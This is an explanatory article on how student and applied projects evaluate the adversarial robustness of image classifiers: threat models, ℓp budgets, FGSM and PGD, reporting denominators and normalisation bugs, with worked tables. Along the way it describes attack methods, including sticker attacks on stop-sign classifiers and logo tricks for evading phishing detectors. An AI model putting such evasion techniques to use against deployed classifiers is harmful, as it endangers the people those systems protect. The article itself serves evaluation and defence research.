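# Evaluating adversarial robustness in student and applied projects: common flaws and how to correct them

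## What a robustness evaluation measures, and how projects usually do it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it draws on both machine learning and computer security. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

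An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch library, reprints the standard illustration, in which changing each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007 makes the network answer "gibbon", while a person still sees a panda. The attacker here targets a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem with its own tests.

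Without limits on the attacker, the evaluation is trivial, because the attacker can replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. For images, the limit is usually on the size of the change, which is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm.

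These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, which most projects scale to between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts only one pixel, by 0.5, the change measures 0.5 in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and 1 in ℓ0. If the attacker instead shifts all 784 pixels by 0.15, the change measures 0.15 in ℓ∞, 4.2 in ℓ2, 117.6 in ℓ1 and 784 in ℓ0. The single-pixel change is larger in ℓ∞ but much smaller in the other three norms. A value such as "ε = 0.15" is therefore meaningless without the norm and the pixel scale.

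### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is an average, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The evaluator estimates it by drawing test images from the same source as the training images and counting how many the model gets right. With 10,000 test images, the estimate will nearly always be within a percentage point of the true figure.

Robustness asks about the worst permitted change to each input, and sampling is a poor way to find a worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. An attacker who looks for the failure on purpose does not need that kind of luck. Their formula for the worst-case loss within a budget is, in slightly adapted notation,

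$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its true label, f is the model, D is the chosen distance, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss on the most damaging permitted version x′ of one input, and the outer expectation averages that loss over inputs. This differs from an ordinary test only in the maximum, which causes nearly all the difficulty.

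If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change causes an error. One minus that share is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change. Leaving the input unchanged is also permitted, so an image that the model gets wrong when clean counts as wrong here too, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

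Carlini and colleagues give a second common measure, the size of the smallest change that causes an error, averaged over inputs. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which this smallest change is larger than ε, so the two measures are closely related, but they have different units. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes researchers for comparing attacks by success rate at a fixed budget in one paper and by median perturbation size in another, which makes the comparisons close to useless.

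### A failed attack proves nothing

Nobody can compute that inner maximum by trying every x′. Even for networks with a single layer the exact calculation under an ℓp limit is NP-hard, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. So an evaluator runs an attack, a search procedure A that takes an input and returns one altered version A(x). As long as A(x) stays within the budget, it is one of the candidates over which the maximum runs, and so

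$$L\big(f(A(x)),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

The measured loss is at most the true worst-case loss. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy and may be much higher.

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, and anyone can check the altered image. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed thousands, and the accuracy figure is the same in both cases. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack. They point out that ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, whereas loss under an attack is biased in the model's favour. Testing on 10,000 images instead of 1,000 reduces the sampling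 error but not this bias.

The gap can be large in practice. Uesato and colleagues attacked published defences again with a stronger search. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up images before classification, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under the earlier style of evaluation, but less than 10% under the new attack. A denoising defence on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, went from 75% to 0%. In both cases, only the attack had changed. Of the five defences in their table, only adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples generated during training, stayed near its original score (47%).

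A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. A student can unintentionally raise the measured robustness by using the wrong step size, running too few steps or introducing a bug in the preprocessing. These mistakes are easy to miss because they improve the results, whereas most bugs in an ordinary machine-learning project make the results look worse, which prompts someone to look for them.

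A stronger attack causes more misclassifications and so gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving, for a given input, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. According to *RobustBench* (2020), this bound is often far below the true value, especially if the model was trained without certification. True robust accuracy lies between the two bounds, and most projects have only the upper one.

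Everyday usage hides the fact that accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the influential work that popularised the term "robust accuracy" defined it as accuracy under a fixed-step run of one particular attack. This definition gives the estimate the same name as the quantity it estimates. It is safer to write "accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1" for what the project measured and to keep "robust accuracy" for the worst case.

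### Which images the score counts

Even with the attack fixed, one run can produce several different scores. If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean test images and 450 of those survive the attack, the score could be 45% of all the images or 50% of the ones it originally classified correctly.

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
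| Accuracy among the initially correct | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Attack success rate among the initially correct | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Attack success rate over all images | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| One minus measured robust accuracy | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |

All of these are defensible, and most appear in the literature. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes accuracy under attack over all N test inputs, but computes the success rate of an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) over the M inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) computes the success rate over all samples instead. The same model under the same attack could thus have a reported "attack success rate" of 45%, 50% or 55%.

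The names of the metrics are also unreliable, because sources define them differently. In HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for adversarial testing, "adversarial" performance covers only the samples that the model initially got right, and "robust" performance covers all of them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all samples. In the example above, a reader who applies one source's definition to the other will be off by five points.

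The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, and still gets 420 of them right under attack. Its robust accuracy is 42%, slightly worse than the first model's 45%. But its attack success rate is 180 out of 600, or 30%, against 50% for the first model, which makes the second model look much more robust. This may be partly because the second model had already misclassified its most fragile images before the attack. *RobustBlack* prefers the success rate because it separates the effect of the attack from differences in clean accuracy, which is reasonable when comparing attacks. Robust accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, because that decision usually depends on how many of all inputs the model will classify correctly.

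If the attack is applied only to images the model initially classifies correctly, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100%. Readers can calculate either score if a project reports the three raw counts (1,000, 900 and 450).

### The usual project

Turning an ordinary test into an adversarial one takes a change to a single argument in the code. A slide in Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows that the standard script evaluates the model on the test inputs, while the adversarial script evaluates it on those inputs after applying an attack, A. The small size of this change probably explains much of the method's popularity in coursework, and also why so many evaluations go wrong, since all the difficulty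 is in A.

Most projects use one of two attacks for A. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind and returns to the permitted region after each. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

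Inkawhich's tutorial is a good example of the usual approach. It loads a small convolutional network already trained on MNIST and runs FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. Accuracy falls from 99.12% on clean images to 71.08% at ε = 0.15 and 14.11% at ε = 0.3. The code skips images that the network already gets wrong but still divides by all 10,000, which is the right denominator for robust accuracy. The tutorial works well as an introduction, but it only demonstrates that an attack can fool the model, and projects go wrong when they use it to measure how robust a model is.

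Many recent papers follow the same pattern. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to pre-trained networks on MNIST, two CIFAR datasets and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests a ResNet-50, a common image network, at a single ε of 0.1 and reports accuracy of 81.48% on clean images, 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. In medical imaging, *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* cites a survey in which FGSM, PGD and related attacks are the frequent choices. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls FGSM the most widely used adversarial evaluation method in the literature.

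FGSM's popularity is a problem for evaluating defences. Carlini and colleagues write that its inventors proposed it to demonstrate a point about the linearity of neural networks, and never intended it as a strong attack for evaluation. They add that many defences that resist it almost perfectly can still be broken. FGSM is enough to show that an undefended model is vulnerable, because a successful attack is sufficient evidence. The 2.00% above is likewise convincing evidence that the model is fragile at that budget, regardless of how strong an attack ten-step PGD is.

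When a project adds a defence, often image preprocessing or a round of adversarial training, and reports higher accuracy under the same attack, its claim now depends on the attack failing. The clinical-auditor study hardens its models by training them on FGSM examples and uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based test. Such a test can support little more than the study's own finding that the hardened models resist FGSM better, and the study acknowledges that FGSM covers only one attack surface.

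### A running example

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) carried out a project of this type at Minot State University and documented it unusually well in *Evasion Attacks*. Their image experiment is the running example here. The model is a compact network with two convolutional layers, a max-pooling layer, a hidden layer of 128 units and a ten-class output. They trained it on the 60,000 MNIST training images for two epochs (two passes through the data) with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, and tested it on the 10,000 test images with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

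They then ran FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ limit at seven values of ε, counting zero, and kept every altered image within the valid pixel range. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point inside the permitted region, with a fixed random seed. At ε = 0.15 one digit 7, which the network had recognised with confidence 0.9986, became a 1 with confidence 0.7069 after a single FGSM step. These are the full accuracy results of Hummel and colleagues, with the difference between the two attacks added in the last column:

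| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

The row for ε = 0.15 illustrates the upper-bound argument. With FGSM alone, the project would have reported that the network withstands the attack on 60.20% of images. With PGD, on the same network and with the same budget, the figure is 32.47%. The FGSM figure was therefore too high by at least 27.73 points, or 2,773 images out of 10,000. The error could be larger, because 32.47% is also only an upper bound and the true value can't be determined from the table.

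Agreement between the attacks also doesn't show that either is strong. At ε = 0.02 they give nearly the same result, probably because few images have a misclassified point that close for any attack to find. At ε = 0.30 the results are again nearly the same, because even one crude step makes the model misclassify almost every image. Anyone who tested only at 0.02 or 0.30 would have concluded that the choice of attack hardly matters.

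Hummel and colleagues also repeated PGD at ε = 0.15 from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. This was a useful check that the result is reproducible, but the true robust accuracy could still be much lower, since an attack can miss the same adversarial examples in all five runs.

Comparing the Minot State model with Inkawhich's is mostly uninformative. The two have similar clean accuracy, and under FGSM at ε = 0.15, accuracy falls to 71.08% for Inkawhich's model and 60.20% for the Minot State one. But FGSM is a weak attack, so both numbers are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the true order could be reversed.

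The choice of denominator makes little difference here because clean accuracy is so close to 100%. Assuming that no initially misclassified image became correct under attack, the PGD success rate at ε = 0.15 is 67.1% among initially correct images, compared with 67.5% for one minus accuracy under attack. For the ResNet-50 with 81.48% clean accuracy, the same two calculations for FGSM give 79.0% and 82.9%.

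This project is better than many of its kind. It tests a range of budgets instead of a single value, runs two attacks, reports its settings, and does not claim that the model is robust. It also adds a simple preprocessing defence that reduces the number of grey levels, and concludes that the partial recovery "does not justify a claim of robustness". A separate experiment on spam messages is described in the paper as a controlled sensitivity study, not as a strong attack. The project is a useful example because its numbers are clean enough to show what an evaluation would still need to support a stronger claim.

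Published research has similar gaps. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single perturbation size only. Carlini and colleagues compiled a long checklist of such flaws, with the warning that a useless defence could pass every item on it. The ones that most often undermine student and applied projects are these, in the order in which an evaluator would run into them:

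- no statement of who the attacker is, what they know and what they may change, and a value of ε copied from elsewhere without a reason;
- conclusions drawn from clean accuracy, or from accuracy at one perturbation size;
- FGSM alone, or PGD with too few steps and default settings;
- high accuracy under attack taken as proof of robustness, with no check on whether the attack was working;
- a defence that faces only attacks designed without knowledge of it;
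- a general claim of robustness based on one kind of change, usually small pixel noise;
- altered inputs that could not exist in the application, such as malware that no longer runs;
- a language model that passes a fixed list of hostile prompts which nobody adapted to it;
- a final score without its denominator, attack settings or code.

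## Stating the attacker and choosing the perturbation budget

A project that claims "our model is robust to adversarial attacks" can dismiss any successful attack if it decides afterwards which attacks count. If every attack counts, the claim is false before any testing. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes to the input, as part of the defence. The evaluator should write down the threat model before running the first attack.

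A threat model also limits which attacks can refute a robustness claim. Suppose a project claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in ℓ2 norm, and someone fools the model with changes of 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm. This result is worth knowing, but it refutes the claim only if the changes also have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5.

### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attackers' objectives into availability breakdown (stopping others from using the system), integrity violation (making the system give wrong outputs) and privacy compromise (extracting private data or the model). Using adversarial examples against a trained model is an integrity violation, and NIST calls this attack evasion.

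Evaluators should specify which errors count as success for the attacker. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are therefore harder, and a model can look much safer when tested against them. In some applications, only one type of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless file as malicious.

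NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box (full knowledge, including of any defence), black-box (little or no knowledge) or gray-box (anything in between). "Black-box" alone is too vague for a threat model, because it covers both an attacker who has never seen the system and one who can send it a million queries. It is better to list what the attacker knows (architecture, weights, training data, preprocessing, defence), what the model returns for a query (a label or confidence scores), and how many queries the attacker can make.

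NIST calls the permitted changes testing data control. For images, this usually means a norm, an ε and a valid pixel range, plus the assumption that the attacker can edit the pixel values that reach the model. Projects often leave this assumption unstated.

A common mistake is to include the attack algorithm in the threat model, as in "the attacker uses PGD with 20 steps". That describes the evaluator's test. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so the number of steps belongs in the description of the experiment.

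### A threat model for a road-sign classifier

Here is a full threat model for a classifier that identifies signs in images from a car's camera. The numbers are invented, and a real project would have to justify each one.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the classifier read a stop sign as any speed-limit sign |
| Knowledge | Architecture, weights, training data, preprocessing and any defence |
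| Access | Unlimited tests on the attacker's own copy; no access to the car's computer or its image files |
| Permitted changes | Black or white stickers on the face of the sign, covering at most 10% of it; drivers must still recognise a stop sign |
| Conditions | Daylight, 5 to 30 metres away, up to 30° off centre |
| Claim | For at least 90% of test signs, no permitted sticker pattern produces a speed-limit reading in more than half the frames of an approach |

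Anyone who finds working sticker patterns for more than 10% of the test signs has contradicted the claim.

The usual student experiment, PGD on the image files at ℓ∞ 8/255, tests a different attack from putting stickers on a road sign. It lets the attacker alter the sky behind the sign, which a sticker can't do, and forbids turning a red patch white, which a sticker does easily. Small pixel changes also tend to stop working when the image is photographed. In Hammel's slides on attacking a sign classifier, the classifier mistakes a stop sign altered at pixel level for a 50 km/h sign when it reads the raw file, but recognises the stop sign again in a smartphone photo of the same image. Hammel concludes that pixel-level attacks need bit-perfect input and white-box access, and that a physical attacker needs larger stickers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a physical attack that misled a sign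 classifier with black and white stickers under varying physical conditions.

Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. This is a plausible claim about the model, even though the particular altered file may not work on the road. But it gives no reason to think that a model which withstands perturbations of 8/255 will also withstand stickers.

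A project that only has image files can still write a sound threat model. For example, it could assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, succeeds by causing any wrong label, and can make any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 to the file. The project would then make no claims about cars.

### What a defender may keep secret

In the sign table, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, stated for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and add that even a black-box threat model should not rely on a secret defence algorithm. Assuming full knowledge has a practical advantage too, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands every attacker who knows less, while a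 black-box result doesn't show whether the model would withstand an attacker who knows more.

A defender may still keep a secret key, but according to Carlini and colleagues, it must generally be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker with query access must be unable to extract it. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to the model's outputs does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

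Student projects most often try to keep the model's weights secret. If the weights leak, replacing them means retraining the model, and an attacker may not need them at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, sometimes on the target's outputs, and then use adversarial examples crafted on the substitute against the target. It would be no better to keep secret the number of grey levels in the Minot State project's preprocessing defence, since an attacker could try every plausible number in minutes.

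### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The attackers in incident records differ greatly from the all-knowing attacker that Kerckhoffs' principle assumes. For their position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these to collect 100 possible adversarial examples. They found blurred or stretched logos, cropped images and altered company names, which are tricks that phishers have used for decades.

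This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page, and in their 2023 slides they answer the title question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack strong enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

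Their other argument is about cost. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake accounts and suspicious activity before a content classifier matters, and the automation check blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time. Counting queries can also misjudge an attacker's effort. In a 2021 phishing-evasion contest, the winning pair used 320 queries and finished after 42 days, while a single contestant used 608 and finished in 12. (The winners were partly waiting to see what their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their work.)

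*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on network intrusion detectors have no access to gradients and that outsiders can't normally query these systems. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that query-based attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than in research papers, which commonly report success rates above 95% with under 1,000 queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines whether the attacks in supposed real-world cases would have served a real attacker's goals, and whether academics carried them out without malice.

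Gradients are only a way of searching for adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who instead tries random modifications and keeps the best one, with the rest of the attack nearly unchanged. This attacker needs more luck or more attempts, but the adversarial examples exist either way, and an evaluator uses gradients to find them faster.

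The two sides partly agree. Carlini and colleagues also ask in their checklist that a defence with a security purpose "realistically models some adversary". A project that makes a security claim should therefore follow Apruzzese and colleagues on the attacker's goal, the permitted changes and the rest of the system, and should include low-effort attacks such as cropping and blurring. It should still test against an attacker with full knowledge.

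They do disagree about defences that stop only poorly informed attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in them because such attackers are more common, whereas Carlini and colleagues see no justification for evaluating against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. A project can report such a result if it limits the claim to the attackers tested, for example "blocks the phishing kits now in circulation", but it can't call the model secure, since the result may not last once attackers learn of the defence.

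A project that studies worst-case behaviour does not need to consider how real attackers behave. The Minot State experiment, for example, tests how a digit classifier behaves under the worst change of a given size. Gradients are a suitable tool for this even if nobody ever attacks a digit classifier, but the results do not measure how likely an attack is.

### Choosing the norm and ε

For a security claim, the norm and ε should be based on what the attacker can physically or technically do. For a worst-case study with an ℓp limit, the main requirement is that no permitted change alters the correct label, because otherwise the evaluation can count a correct prediction as an error. The norm should also suit the data. Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0 for binary features, where it counts how many the attacker flips.

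These are the customary budgets for images with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Norm | Usual ε | In steps of 1/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 (0.031) | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 if spread evenly |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 (0.016) | 4 |

The CIFAR and ImageNet values come from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *RobustBench* took them from earlier papers on the grounds that perturbations of this size should not change an image's true label. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) credits Madry and colleagues, who developed adversarial training with PGD, with making 8/255 the standard for CIFAR-10. The MNIST value is also the largest budget in both Inkawhich's tutorial and the Minot State project.

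Comparability with other results is enough reason to use a dataset's customary budget on that dataset. Using the same budget on another dataset requires a new argument that the perturbations leave the true labels unchanged. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so the MNIST budget would make the task impossible on CIFAR-10. The undefended Minot State model kept 93.90% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at 0.05, which is larger than the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so that budget is too easy a test on MNIST.

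The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can be too large for medical images. If a lesion on an X-ray is six grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight grey levels can erase it, and "healthy" becomes a reasonable answer. An ℓ2 budget should also account for image size. If an image's width and height are doubled by repeating each pixel, the same visible change has twice the ℓ2 length because it covers four times as many values, while its ℓ∞ size stays the same.

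Some budgets are so large that no classifier can be robust. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid grey. This works because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. More generally, if two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them, and the classifier must get at least one of the two wrong.

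A simple way to check a proposed ε is to attack a few dozen images at that budget and show the results to people who haven't seen the originals. If they start to disagree with the labels, ε is too large. Even if ε passes this check, a project should still measure accuracy over a range of budgets.

### The budget the code actually applies

A well-chosen ε can still end up in the wrong units. Many image models expect standardised inputs, meaning that the code subtracts a mean μ from each colour channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation σ:

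$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \Delta x=\sigma\,\Delta z$$

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, z is the standardised value, and Δ marks a change. If the attack receives z and applies ε = 8/255 to it, the real pixel change is only σ × 8/255. With the usual CIFAR-10 standard deviations of 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616 for red, green and blue, the project has tested about 2/255 while reporting 8/255. Other input scales cause similar errors:

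| Scale of the inputs given to the attack | Largest pixel change at "ε = 8/255", in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Standardised CIFAR-10 (red, green, blue) | 1.98, 1.95, 2.09 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.03 |

Applying ε to normalized pixels can greatly inflate the measured accuracy. The usual standard deviation for MNIST is 0.3081, so an intended ε of 0.3 becomes 0.092 on the original pixel scale. The Minot State project scaled its pixels correctly and measured 0.41% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.30. With this error, the same network would have scored above 75%, because its accuracy at 0.10 was still 75.14%.

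Clipping can cause a related bug that makes the model look worse than it is. Attack code usually clips altered values to the range 0 to 1, but standardised CIFAR-10 values run from about −2 to 2. Every value below the channel mean therefore becomes 0, and many of the bright ones become 1. The bug is detectable because accuracy falls even at ε = 0, where it should equal clean accuracy.

The safest fix is to make standardisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on pixels from 0 to 1 and the code can use ε as written. For ℓ∞, one can instead divide ε by each channel's standard deviation, which for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 gives 0.127, 0.129 and 0.120. For ℓ2, no single rescaled ε is exact when the standard deviations differ.

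Whichever fix the project uses, it should convert some altered images back to the 0–255 scale, subtract the originals and print the largest absolute difference. For PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, this difference should be very close to 8. If it is about 2, the attack is still applying the budget to standardised inputs.

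## What clean accuracy and a single perturbation size leave out

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates inputs with different labels. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each test image falls. Robust accuracy also depends on how far each image is from the boundary, which a test on unaltered images doesn't measure. The Minot State network classified 98.63% of clean digits correctly, but at most 32.47% at ε = 0.15.

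### Why random noise is a weak test

An easy way to go beyond clean accuracy is to add random noise to the test images. A linear model is enough to explain why this reveals so little about the worst case. Suppose a model computes the score

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_ix_i+b$$

from an input with d values, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. A change δ to the input shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move each value by up to ε in either direction. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, so that all the small shifts add up:

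$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}w\cdot\delta=-\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|=-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value changes by +ε or −ε, most of the resulting shifts in the score cancel. The total shift has mean zero and variance ε² times the sum of the squared weights, so its typical size (one standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂. If all d weights have the same size m, the attack shifts the score by εmd and the noise shifts it by about εm√d. The ratio is √d, which is 28 for MNIST (784 values) and about 55 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). It is smaller when the weights differ in size.

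For example, take an MNIST image with a score of 1 and weights of size 0.01. The attack changes the answer as soon as ε exceeds 0.128. Random noise at ε = 0.3, more than twice that size, has a typical effect of only 0.084 on the score. It would take a deviation of about 12 standard deviations to change the answer, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. (This ignores the limits of the valid pixel range.)

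*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, used this argument to show that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to the non-linearity of neural networks. The attack in the derivation is FGSM, so one FGSM step finds the exact worst case on a linear score. It can miss the worst case on a neural network because the slope changes along the way.

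The effect of dimension partly carries over to networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if the decision boundary is nearly flat around the image, random noise must be about √d times as long, in ℓ2 norm, as the smallest adversarial change to change the classification. If an attacker can pick the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). On CIFAR-10, control over 30 random directions would reduce the factor from 55 to about 10. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives similar results for other kinds of noise and confirms the predictions experimentally.

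Heavy random noise can leave a prediction unchanged even when a much smaller adversarial perturbation would change it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 per value, or 46 of 255 grey levels, has an ℓ2 length of about 10 on a CIFAR-10 image. If the decision boundary were flat and 0.36 away, the image would keep its label in about 98% of noise draws, but an attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change the label every time. The noise test is still the right one for measuring robustness to sensor noise.

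The derivation also gives the distance to the boundary. For a linear score, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* proves that the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

$$\min\|\delta\|_p=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For ℓ∞, the denominator is ‖w‖₁, which can differ greatly between two models with the same clean accuracy. For example, one model might give a weight of 0.1 to each of 16 pixels and ignore the rest. An image with a score of 0.46 is then 0.46/1.6 = 0.29 from the boundary. A second model might use the same weights but also give −0.01 to each of 300 border pixels that are black (value 0) in every test image, so both models compute the same score for every clean test image. But an attacker can lower the second model's score by brightening the border, so the same image is only 0.46/4.6 = 0.10 from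 that model's boundary.

### The gap between clean and attacked accuracy

Projects often summarise an attack as a drop, such as "accuracy fell by 39 points", and then treat the model with the smallest drop as the most robust. Results from Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) show how this can go wrong. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, they ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for BIM, the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD but has no random start. The gap is the difference between the two accuracy columns.

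| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under BIM, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | Gap (points) | Median smallest change found (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 84.9 | 56.8 | 28.1 | 0.037 |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training with PGD) | 87.3 | 48.3 | 39.0 | 0.030 |
| Convex (certified training) | 66.3 | 34.3 | 32.0 | 0.016 |
| RSE (random noise inside an ensemble) | 86.1 | 23.5 | 62.6 | 0.018 |
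| ADP (ensemble of diverse networks) | 94.1 | 12.2 | 81.9 | 0.008 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 3.2 | 77.7 | 0.008 |
| DeepDefense (training with a penalty on fragile points) | 79.7 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 0.001 |
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.002 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how defenses rank under attack. ADP has the highest clean accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 12.2% under attack, while TRADES has 56.8% under attack despite a clean accuracy nine points lower than ADP's.

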